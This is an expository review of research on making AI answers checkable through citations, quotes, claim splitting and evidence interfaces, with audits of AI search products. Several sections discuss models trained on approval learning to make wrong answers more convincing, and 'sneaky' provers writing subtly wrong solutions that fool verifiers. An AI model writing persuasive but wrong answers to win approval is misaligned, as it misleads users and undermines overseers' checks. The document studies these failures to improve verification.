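The researchers' own systems kept citation precision between 95% and 100%, even in the abstractive form, because they chose the quotes first. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this approach. A model selects relevant passages from the sources, sorts them into groups, and writes one sentence from each group. Each sentence cites the passages it was written from, so the citations are seldom irrelevant.

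Worledge and colleagues used a variant in which GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer first and then rewrote it in the freer forms. It could cite only the quotes in that first answer to support the new sentences.

A system that adds citations afterwards searches for passages that match a finished sentence, and it can choose one that has similar wording but doesn't support the sentence. For example, Vertex attached a passage about punctuation from the style guide of the International Organization for Standardization to an answer about why people use plain English, probably because both mentioned being easy to understand. Shared keywords explained about two-thirds of the precision failures that the researchers reviewed for GPT-4 with Vertex, and three-quarters of those for Gemini.

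Searching afterwards is also harder when a claim needs several sources. To support a statement about someone's maternal grandfather, a system may need one page that names the person's mother and another that names her father. Neither page supports the claim alone, so a search that tests one passage at a time will reject both. Testing combinations takes far more computation, since 50 candidate passages form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three.

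The Stanford comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, however. GPT-4 with Vertex also wrote its answers without seeing any sources, so it may have made claims that none of the retrieved pages could support.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) viewed adding citations after writing more favourably in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the best results for citing during writing were 94% for citation correctness but only 27% for coverage, defined here as the share of the known correct sources that the system cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and 74% for coverage. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work, and citing during writing where precision matters most.

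The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because most of the methods that Saxena and colleagues tested used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and inserting citations while writing is different from selecting quotes beforehand. Their results do suggest that adding citations later doesn't have to mean low coverage.

### Shorter citations can leave out the evidence

Slobodkin and colleagues also timed annotators, but they varied the length of the cited text rather than the form of the answer. Some annotators checked text that cited whole documents, and others checked text that cited selected passages.

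| Task | Time with whole documents | Time with selected passages | Full support with whole documents | Full support with selected passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several documents | 47 seconds | 22 seconds | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Answers to questions | 59 seconds | 35 seconds | 87.6% | 94.4% |

For the answers, the cited text was about 45 times shorter, but checking time fell by only 41%. Annotators may have skimmed the long documents, or they may have spent much of their time understanding the sentence and comparing it with the evidence, which they still have to do when the citation is shorter.

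Some sentences in the summaries weren't fully supported because the cited passages were too narrow. About 42% of the sentences counted as unsupported had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence as the cited passage or in an adjacent sentence. Readers could often find that detail if they were shown a little of the surrounding text.

People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested that direct excerpts from sources would make answers easier to check. Current models can supply excerpts, but often quote too little. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 222 AI-written clinical questions, along with relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to answer briefly in their own words and attach an exact quote to every claim.

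Eleven of the 14 models attached exact quotes to at least 90% of their claims, but those quotes fully supported only 33% to 78% of the claims, depending on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotes to 98.0% of its claims, and the quotes fully supported 37.1% of the claims. In one case it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote gave the dose and the purpose without the week.

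The evidence was usually available, since the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1% when an AI judge searched the guideline sections the model had read. The judge's ratings closely matched those of two of the researchers. Explicitly asking for quotes that cover every point of a claim improved the results for most models but didn't close the gap. Zhang and colleagues didn't time any readers, but a reader who wants to confirm a detail missing from the quote has to open the guideline.

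### When faster checks catch fewer errors

Faster checking is an improvement only if people still catch the errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested both speed and accuracy with 63 students, who judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some students saw plain answers, and others saw answers with coloured highlights linking phrases to the matching facts in the question. Each student had up to two minutes per answer, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

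| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers that students accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that students accepted | 28% | 45% |

The highlights cut students' time by about a quarter but increased overreliance by 17 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the highlights tended to make students believe an answer was correct. The students varied widely, and the highlights pointed to facts in the question rather than to outside sources, so cited quotes might not have the same effect.

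Average accuracy over all answers can rise even when students accept more wrong answers. At these rates, a student who judged 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones would make about 79 correct decisions with highlights and 78 without, but would accept about nine of the wrong answers with highlights and six without.

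## Training models to give answers that people can check

Most of the systems in the last section followed instructions about how to quote and cite. Developers can also train a model to give checkable answers, often with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the model is repeatedly adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score reflects how well supported an answer looks, training may help readers confirm right answers, but it may also make them less likely to doubt wrong ones, as the coloured highlights did.

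### Exact quotes in GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt, GopherCite, which DeepMind built from its language model Gopher. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, processed long passages from the resulting pages, and wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page, separated by special markers. One answer about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo* was "A Great Dane dog", followed by a sentence from the show's page that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

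A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, which Gopher chose from a vocabulary of 32,000. Once GopherCite had started a quote, software could block any token that would make the quote differ from the source. This constraint was still a prototype, so the researchers also subtracted points during training if a quote didn't match the page, was very short or came with the wrong title. Even without the constraint, about 75% of the quotes were exact after a brief first stage of training.

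Software can confirm that a quote is exact, but not so easily that it supports the claim. For that, the researchers relied on people.

### Turning ratings into a reward

Paid raters saw a question with two answers, each made up of a claim and a quote. They judged whether each claim was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. The instructions required evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". This standard depends on what convinces the rater, unlike the usual test of support ("according to this source, the claim holds").

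The researchers then trained a smaller model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences from 33,242 comparisons. It received the quote but not the whole page, because users would see only the quote. About one in six comparisons came from FEVER, the collection of factual claims mentioned earlier, which people had already labelled as supported or refuted. Some of these compared a real supporting quote with random sentences, to teach the reward model that a quote has to be relevant.

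The reward model scored answers during reinforcement learning. It could also pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to the same question. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported. "Before" refers to a version of Gopher that had only learned to imitate about 5,000 well-rated answers.

| | Google searches (115 questions) | Requests for simple explanations (121 questions) |
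|---|---|---|
| First answer, before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of 64, before reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Best of 64 (searches) or 16 (explanations), after reinforcement learning | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answers and passages chosen by people | 83.5% | not tested |

Choosing among candidates helped more than reinforcement learning. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the difference between 80.0% and 74.8% may be due to chance. The researchers selected the explanation questions in a way that probably made them easier to answer with a source.

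GopherCite could also decline to answer, returning "I don't know" if the best candidate's score fell below a chosen threshold. When it answered only 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose to about 90% for searches and 80% for explanations.

Out of 100 searches, GopherCite would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered everything, or 63 good and 7 bad if it declined 30. Declining therefore removes 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. This is worthwhile for a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones, but less so for one who can reject a bad answer by glancing at the quote. The study didn't measure how often users could do this, since its raters judged answer quality, not whether quotes improved anyone's decisions.

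### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out false answers, including popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. But when raters compared the claims with a list of trusted answers, they found only 22.2% of the answers both true and informative. The original Gopher, which gave no quotes, scored 21.2%.

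When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The sources accurately describe the slogan and the novel, but the answers are false in the real world. Raters marked both answers as supported, even though they were instructed to reject answers they knew to be false and their comments suggest that they noticed the problem.

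The researchers blame the format as well as the raters. If no page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow, a system that must quote a source cannot support the true answer. Negative claims such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher" pose the same problem. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because an article had debunked the myth that they use only 10%.

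A quote can also mislead by omission. GopherCite gave one quote per answer, so it could cite a single striking study and leave out several failed replications. Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second model to search for evidence against the claim.

### Why approval is a risky target

GopherCite's reward was mostly a prediction of whether people would approve of a claim and its quote. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch.

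The example from the first section, with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, shows how this can happen. Suppose training changes how the answers are written but not how many are right.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total approved (of 100) | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 14 | 86 | 70% |
| Right answers become clearer | 76 | 14 | 90 | 70% |
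| Wrong answers become more convincing | 72 | 18 | 90 | 90% |
| Right answers become clearer and errors easier to spot | 76 | 7 | 83 | 35% |

A reward based on approval would treat clearer right answers and more convincing wrong ones the same, since both raise the total to 90. It would also penalise helping users spot more errors, the change that helps them most, because they would then approve of fewer answers.

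Training a model to give answers that look well supported will make its answers easy to check only if the judge catches every wrong answer. If the judge misses some, the reward has to use information the judge doesn't have, such as an answer key, to penalize wrong answers that fool the judge.

### Training against a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI designed a reward of this kind for primary-school mathematics problems. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), uses "legibility" for how easy a solution is to check. A model rewarded only for reaching the right answer solved many more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People took longer to judge these solutions and made more mistakes in doing so.

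The alternative uses a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score them. In the first stage of each training round, the verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher. In the second, the prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" role gives the highest reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it scores highly. An answer key determines which solutions are right. The next round's verifier then trains on these new solutions, including the wrong ones that the previous verifier scored highly.

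The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one was a rambling discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated how much two flatmates would each owe if they split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and put each share at $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution is orderly and follows from that one error.

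The method worked best when the verifier was between about 60 and 1,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by the computing power used to train them. The solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller, and were often right but hard to read when it was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the reasoning, and that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out that badly chosen training settings explain the failures.

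They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, without an answer key. In each round, the prover eventually got fewer than 20% of the problems right while still earning high scores. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool. But in a small pilot study, people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions.

### The test with human checkers

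In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Half of the solutions they saw were correct. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

The checkers became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds of training. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the model had before any of this training, but its solutions were only about as easy to check as that model's.

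This training also lowered accuracy somewhat. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the OpenAI prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to give right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

The published accuracy figures don't separate overreliance from underreliance. The wrong solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to deceive. In the pilot study, ten people became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue might explain the decline. If the effect is real, training that makes a model's honest work easier to check also teaches it to write more deceptive work when prompted.

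All of this work concerns school mathematics, not facts about the world. Each problem had one known answer, and a checker needed only the problem and some arithmetic. Checking a factual claim usually requires outside evidence, and many questions have no answer key to train with. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility would carry over from subjects with answer keys to those without, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

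Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by having one model learn to solve problems and another rewrite each solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. On a similar set of school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for their version of the single-prover method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

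### Using annotated answers as a key

For factual questions, researchers can replace the answer key with reference answers that already have the correct sources attached. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, this way. After each sentence, the trained model lists the source sentences it relied on and labels each link as quotation, compression (roughly, summarising) or inference (roughly, drawing a conclusion). If accurate, these labels could show readers which sentences need the most careful checking.

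OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed sources and labels for existing answers, and human annotators and experts corrected or discarded the bad ones to produce the reference answers. One part of the reward measured how closely the wording matched the reference answer. The other compared the source links and gave credit for a link only if its document, sentence and label were all correct. If the reference lists two links for an answer sentence, and GenProve finds both source sentences but mislabels one, it scores 50% on that answer sentence.

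GenProve scored 51.2% for its links on this strict measure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 17.9%, but only GenProve had been trained on the dataset. When the researchers counted only whether GenProve cited the right documents, its score rose to 92.4%. Finding the right document is evidently much easier than identifying the exact sentence and how the answer uses it. Inference was harder to get right than quotation, and inferences are where readers most need guidance.

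Wei and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the reward. BLEU is a standard measure of how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

| Training | Score for source links | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference answers only | 50.5 | 41.8 |
| Imitation, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 |
| Imitation, then reward for source links only | 60.3 | 24.6 |
| Imitation, then reward for wording only | 24.7 | 11.9 |

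Rewarding only the source links produced the best links but much worse answers, a trade-off similar to the legibility tax. Rewarding only the wording halved the score for links and even made the wording much less like the reference, possibly because this reward was averaged over the sentences the model wrote, so a very short answer with one close match could score well. GenProve's linking ability came mostly from imitation, since reinforcement learning with both rewards added less than one point.

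These scores measure how well GenProve reproduced the references. The study did not test whether the labels helped readers check an answer faster or catch more errors.

### Other ways to reward citations

Some recent systems make certain errors impossible, much as GopherCite's constraint prevented invented quotes. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a passage of academic writing should cite. The model has to choose a paper it has retrieved from Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, so it can't cite one that doesn't exist. It gets a reward only for choosing the paper the original author cited, even though another might support the passage equally well.

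Other methods reward the model for finding its own mistakes. *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to draft an answer with citations, classify the errors in those citations and write a corrected version. The model is rewarded for classifying the errors correctly and for improving on the draft.

A cheaper option, which needs no reference answers, is to have another AI model judge whether each citation supports its claim. But this brings back the problem of approval, because the model in training can be rewarded when the judge wrongly accepts a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses such a judge to train research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The judge's instructions allow it to rate a statement "fully supported" if the cited text supports "most information" in it. The aspirin recommendation from the last section could pass this test, because its quote supported everything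 except the week.

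## Splitting an answer into claims and linking each one to evidence

Most of the citations described so far are attached to whole sentences, so a citation can support one claim in a sentence but not the others. Software can make unsupported claims easier to spot by splitting an answer into claims and linking each one to its own evidence.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks about a free-breakfast scheme in Eastmere, an imaginary town, and an AI answers: "Six Eastmere schools served free breakfasts in 2021, and attendance there probably rose by 4% as a result. The scheme cost £90,000, and the council plans to repeat it."

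The source is a council report with three relevant sentences: "Six schools offered free breakfasts in 2021 at a cost of £90,000. Attendance at those schools rose by 4% that year. Attendance at the town's other schools rose by 5%."

A language model first splits the answer into claims. If a claim makes no sense alone, such as "The council plans to repeat it", the model replaces "it" with the name of the scheme. Software then looks for a passage in the source that matches each claim, and marks any claim that has no match. Some systems also list relevant statements in the source that the answer left out.

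| Claim in the answer | Evidence in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six Eastmere schools served free breakfasts in 2021 | First sentence | Supported |
| Attendance at the six schools rose by 4% in 2021 | Second sentence | Supported |
| The Eastmere breakfast scheme cost £90,000 | First sentence | Supported |
| Eastmere council plans to repeat the breakfast scheme | None | Unsupported |
| None | Attendance at the other schools rose by 5% | Left out |

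Checking whole sentences would show only that the second one has a problem. The table shows that the report confirms the cost but not the plan to repeat the scheme.

The same text can score very differently when graded by claim rather than by sentence. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had an AI grader compare answers from five models with Wikipedia. In biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct, but only 46% of the sentences were. Sentences contained about five claims on average, and one wrong claim is enough to make a sentence wrong. Claims were also easier to grade consistently. When a second AI regraded a sample, it agreed with the first on 89% to 92% of the claims, depending on the model that wrote them, and on about 82% to 85% of the sentences.

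### How well models split text

Two of the researchers checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 were unclear without context that the model had left out. The model had also missed three claims. This error rate is low, but each answer contained about 27 claims, so readers would find an average of nearly one unclear claim per answer. The answers were also encyclopaedia-style texts on topics such as people, mountains and nerves, which are probably easier to split into claims than an argument.

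Splitting also lets software delete the claims with the lowest confidence scores. When Bouchard and colleagues removed half the claims from the Gemini biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this would delete about 23 wrong ones and 27 right ones. The researchers warn that shortening the text makes it seem more certain, because readers no longer see which parts were uncertain. This could increase overreliance on the errors that remain.

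### What splitting can lose

The table leaves out the most important statement in the Eastmere answer, which is that attendance "probably" rose "as a result" of the breakfasts. The extracted claim is only that attendance rose. The report supports this weaker claim, so the statement about the cause is never checked. A model could also keep the cause but drop "probably", which would turn a guess into a flat assertion.

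The answer could mislead even if it never mentioned a cause. "Six schools served free breakfasts, and attendance there rose by 4%" suggests that the breakfasts worked. Both claims are true, but attendance rose more at the schools without the scheme. The reader can't discover this by checking the claims one at a time, and needs the last row of the table, which shows what the answer left out.

Some automated checkers ignore this problem by design. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as true if all the smaller claims split from it are true. Similarly, the researchers who checked the 410 claims looked for wrong, unclear and missing ones but didn't test whether the claims together gave the same impression as the original answer.

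A short claim can also be true but lose the context that made it informative. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor", which comes from a sentence that calls her a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. Some automated checkers turn each claim into a question and test whether a model answers it consistently. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, so a model that sometimes answers "comedian" and sometimes "writer" will seem unreliable even though both answers are correct. Asking which professions she had avoids this, but the right answer is then the whole list rather than the claim being checked.

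### How small a claim should be

Smaller claims aren't always easier for software to check. Lu and colleagues repeatedly merged single-fact claims in pairs until some contained 16 facts. They also split single-fact claims into nearly empty ones, such as "String exists" from "The String is a collection of poetry".

They then tested three small language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, as checkers. They measured each model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false", which closely tracked its accuracy. Each model was most confident at a different claim size, depending partly on whether it received evidence or examples. For example, one Llama model with retrieved evidence was most confident about claims that contained two facts. When the researchers trained a program to decide how far to split each claim for a given checker, accuracy averaged 12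 percentage points higher than with existing splitting methods.

Splitting an answer too finely makes false alarms more likely, because the checker could wrongly reject each extra claim. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 95% of true claims and its mistakes are independent. If a true sentence contains five claims, the checker will accept all of them only 77% of the time. With 16 claims, this falls to 44%.

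People might prefer claims of yet another size, because they have limited time and can get bored with claims like "String exists". The user studies of PaperTrail, SymGen and BLIP, three systems that link AI answers to evidence, don't show which size people prefer, since none of them varied claim size alone.

### How PaperTrail works

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers ask questions about scientific papers. The system extracts claims from both the papers and the AI's answers, then compares the two lists.

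Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the claims in each paragraph of the papers. Software finds possible evidence for each claim by searching the paper for sentences with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, one model answers it and another splits the answer into claims. The system then selects the papers' claims relevant to the question and pairs them with equivalent claims in the answer.

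The screen has three panels. The user writes on the left and chats with the AI in the middle, where they can click each claim in an answer. The right panel shows relevant claims from the papers, on teal cards if the answer included them and red cards if it didn't. A bar at the top shows how many of the relevant claims the answer included.

PaperTrail can therefore show what an answer leaves out, which ordinary citations can't do. In the Eastmere example, the 5% rise at the other schools would appear on a red card if the system judged it relevant to the user's question.

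Its warnings about unsupported evidence are less reliable. They depend on a score for how similar two texts are in meaning, and the researchers chose the cut-off after trying five examples. Two sentences that differ only in one number can score as very similar, so the system could miss a wrong figure. It can also give a false alarm if it didn't select the relevant evidence, and the researchers note that users can't easily tell a false alarm from a real error.

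The researchers also tested how well PaperTrail extracts claims from scientific text, using two existing collections of claims. It found 62% of the claims in the first collection and 88% in the second. Only 69% and 63% of the claims it extracted matched a claim in the collections, which the researchers attribute mainly to PaperTrail splitting the text more finely. They inspected the unmatched claims from the second collection and found that most were valid.

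### Less trust, but no clear change in editing

The user study had 26 participants, all NASA scientists and engineers. Each did two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface, and the researchers randomised which interface came first. In the first task, participants edited a 300-word AI draft that compared four papers about Mars exploration. In the second, they edited an AI-written defence of one of the papers. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task.

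The simpler interface used for comparison already let participants click a highlighted sentence in an AI answer to see the exact source text. The study therefore tested whether claim-by-claim evidence improves on good sentence-level citations, not whether it is better than a bare link.

The researchers measured reliance by how closely the final text resembled the AI draft, on a scale from 0 (a complete rewrite) to 1 (no changes). A difference is usually considered statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

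| Average | Sentence citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Similarity to the AI draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

PaperTrail lowered trust in the AI by about half a point, but participants kept slightly more of its draft. Their confidence in their own work didn't change significantly. The comparison doesn't include the time they took or the accuracy of their edited texts.

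Lower trust would be useful if it came from noticing unsupported claims and omissions, but it may also have come from frustration with the interface, which participants found harder to use. People who rated an interface as less usable also trusted the AI less, with a correlation of about 0.7 for both interfaces. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have distinguished the AI from its interface.

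### Why participants didn't edit more

The researchers suggest that participants became more sceptical but lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. More than half mentioned time pressure in their comments. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, though it answered a list of prepared questions instantly. Some participants found the screen cluttered, and one could read only a line or two at a time on a laptop.

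These explanations are plausible but limited. The time guidance was the same for both interfaces, so it can explain why people edited little overall better than why the interfaces didn't differ. The complaints about complexity fit the lower usability score but not the workload scores, which were almost identical.

The result also fits the cost-benefit theory from the maze experiments. Checking a claim about an unfamiliar Mars paper takes effort. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and nobody was going to use or grade their texts, so they had little to gain from finding an error.

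Another possibility is that participants relied on PaperTrail to warn them and left passages alone when they saw no serious warning. That would be sensible if the warnings were accurate. The researchers raise this possibility but have no measure that could test it.

### Could the study have detected a change?

With 26 participants, the study could reliably detect only a large change in editing. How large the change had to be depends on how consistently each person edited across the two tasks. The published averages and test results imply that participants' scores for the two interfaces correlated at about 0.6 for trust and 0.4 for confidence, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for editing.

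On that assumption, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change in similarity of about 15 points, such as a fall from 0.73 to 0.58, which would mean participants changed about 42% of the text instead of 27%. The detectable change would be 10 points if the correlation was 0.8, and about 20 points if it was zero.

Under the same assumption, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 points more editing with PaperTrail to 12 points less. This makes a very large increase in editing unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

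A larger study with the same measure still couldn't show whether PaperTrail reduces overreliance, because reliance is measured by how closely the final text matches the draft. If a draft contains one wrong number, a participant who corrects only that number is scored as relying heavily on the draft, while one who rewrites a third of it to improve the style and leaves the error in place is scored as relying less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because they didn't assess the quality of the edited texts. They recommend that experts do this in future studies without knowing which interface each participant used.

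### Links to data fields

SymGen, from *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), avoids much of PaperTrail's matching problem because its links point to fields in structured data instead of passages of prose. In a match report, for instance, a player's score could link to the cell that contains it, so the reader only has to compare two values. This can save a lot of searching, since the sports data used to evaluate SymGen averaged 644 fields per example.

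In a user study, participants decided whether each example of text was correct, with and without SymGen's links. They took an average of 1.98 minutes with the links and 2.50 minutes without, or about 21% less time. With the links, they were also slightly more confident (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44) and found the task easier (4.14 compared with 3.63, on a scale where 5 means the least effort). But people can check faster and still accept more wrong answers, as the experiment with coloured highlights showed.

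SymGen's participants had an easier task than PaperTrail's because they only had to judge a text, while PaperTrail's had to improve one. SymGen's approach works best when the facts are in a table or database. A link to a data field can confirm that attendance rose by 4%, but it can't show whether free breakfasts caused the increase.

### The least evidence that gives the same answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a system that looks for a small set of sentences in a document to serve as evidence for a model's answer. Given only those sentences, the same model must give the same answer as it did from the full document. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

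The researchers developed BLIP partly for journalists who study police records. In one example, the journalists need the names of officers who used force from a 35-page document, and the project covers more than 3,500 cases. Testing every set of sentences would be far too slow, so BLIP first divides the document into 20 blocks and looks for a few that are enough to reproduce the answer. It then removes sentences from those blocks until it can't remove any more without losing the answer.

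On three sets of questions, the recommended version of BLIP reduced the documents to 3–8% of their length, at about the cost of answering the question again. Asking a model which sentences supported its answer was less reliable. The sentences OpenAI's GPT-4o chose reproduced the answer about 74% of the time.

Reproducing an answer doesn't make it correct. If the model misread a sentence, it may misread it again, and BLIP will return that sentence as the evidence. Seeing the sentence can still help a reader who notices the mistake.

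Showing only the minimal evidence also hides omissions. If someone asks how much attendance rose at the Eastmere schools with free breakfasts, BLIP can drop the sentence about the other schools, because the answer is 4% with or without it. PaperTrail could show that sentence on a red card, but the user would have more to read.

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP with eight people, who judged AI answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Participants saw BLIP's evidence, passages from an ordinary similarity search, or no evidence. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's evidence at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the search results. They said BLIP's evidence contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search results.

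These are opinions from a very small group, and the researchers report no times, accuracy or confidence scores. They estimate that with BLIP, people have to read only 3% to 12% of a document. But they calculated this from the length of the evidence, assuming that people read all of it and nothing else, rather than measuring how much anyone read.

The participants' comments show that people and models need different amounts of context. BLIP kept a mention of Amazon that the model needed to answer a question about the number of employees, but the participants already knew which company it was. The evidence from a police report mentioned an "involved officer" but didn't make clear whether he had used force. The model could reproduce its answer from that passage, but a person needed more of the report to judge whether the answer was right.

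## Citations in public AI search: how often they hold up and how often they are opened

Few people have used PaperTrail, SymGen or BLIP. Most people come across AI citations in products such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary search results. Google reported in 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion users. Some researchers have audited the citations in these products, and others have recorded how often people open them.

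### The 2023 audit

Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four AI search engines in 2023, using the strict rule for citation precision described in the first section. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to, and citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences.

The first figure measures precision and the second measures coverage. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the companies have since changed their models and search methods.

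### What the 11% counts

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11 percent of claims in AI Overviews lacked support from their citations. Popular Science described these claims as "results," but the figure is not a share of search results or overviews.

For 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 Google searches taken from Google's public lists of trending topics. An AI overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast split each overview into claims and compared every claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

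| Verdict | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. | That end time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
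| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival | Other sellers, but not AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11%. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and only 41.9% of overviews had proper support for every claim, though fewer than 3% lacked support for most of their claims. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be free of them, so they must be concentrated in certain overviews.

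The 11% doesn't measure citation precision or coverage, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight. A reader who opened only the link beside a claim might find nothing relevant if the support was on a different page.

For these reasons, comparing the 11% with the 2023 results, or with the 15.0% coverage that Worledge and colleagues measured for Gemini in 2024, can't show how much citations have improved. The same text can score much worse by sentence than by claim, as the Gemini biographies in the last section did.

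### How firm the 11% is

Part of the 11% probably arises because Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which supplied 14.2% of the citations. The rate would fall to about 5.3% if, in every overview that cited such a site, the uncollected pages supported all the claims that the other pages contradicted or didn't mention. That assumption is very generous, and they treat 5.3% as a floor.

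Weather forecasts caused another problem because the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it, so temperatures that Google reported correctly may have counted as unsupported. Only 48% of the claims in the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, counted as supported. But the category produced fewer than 2% of the overviews, so it probably adds no more than about one percentage point to the overall share of unsupported claims.

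Other choices made the rate look lower. Claims rated "loosely supported" counted as supported, including the one about the Oscars, whose source gave the end time for the wrong year. Rejecting all of these claims would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%. The model that split up the overviews also missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample of 100, and nobody checked those.

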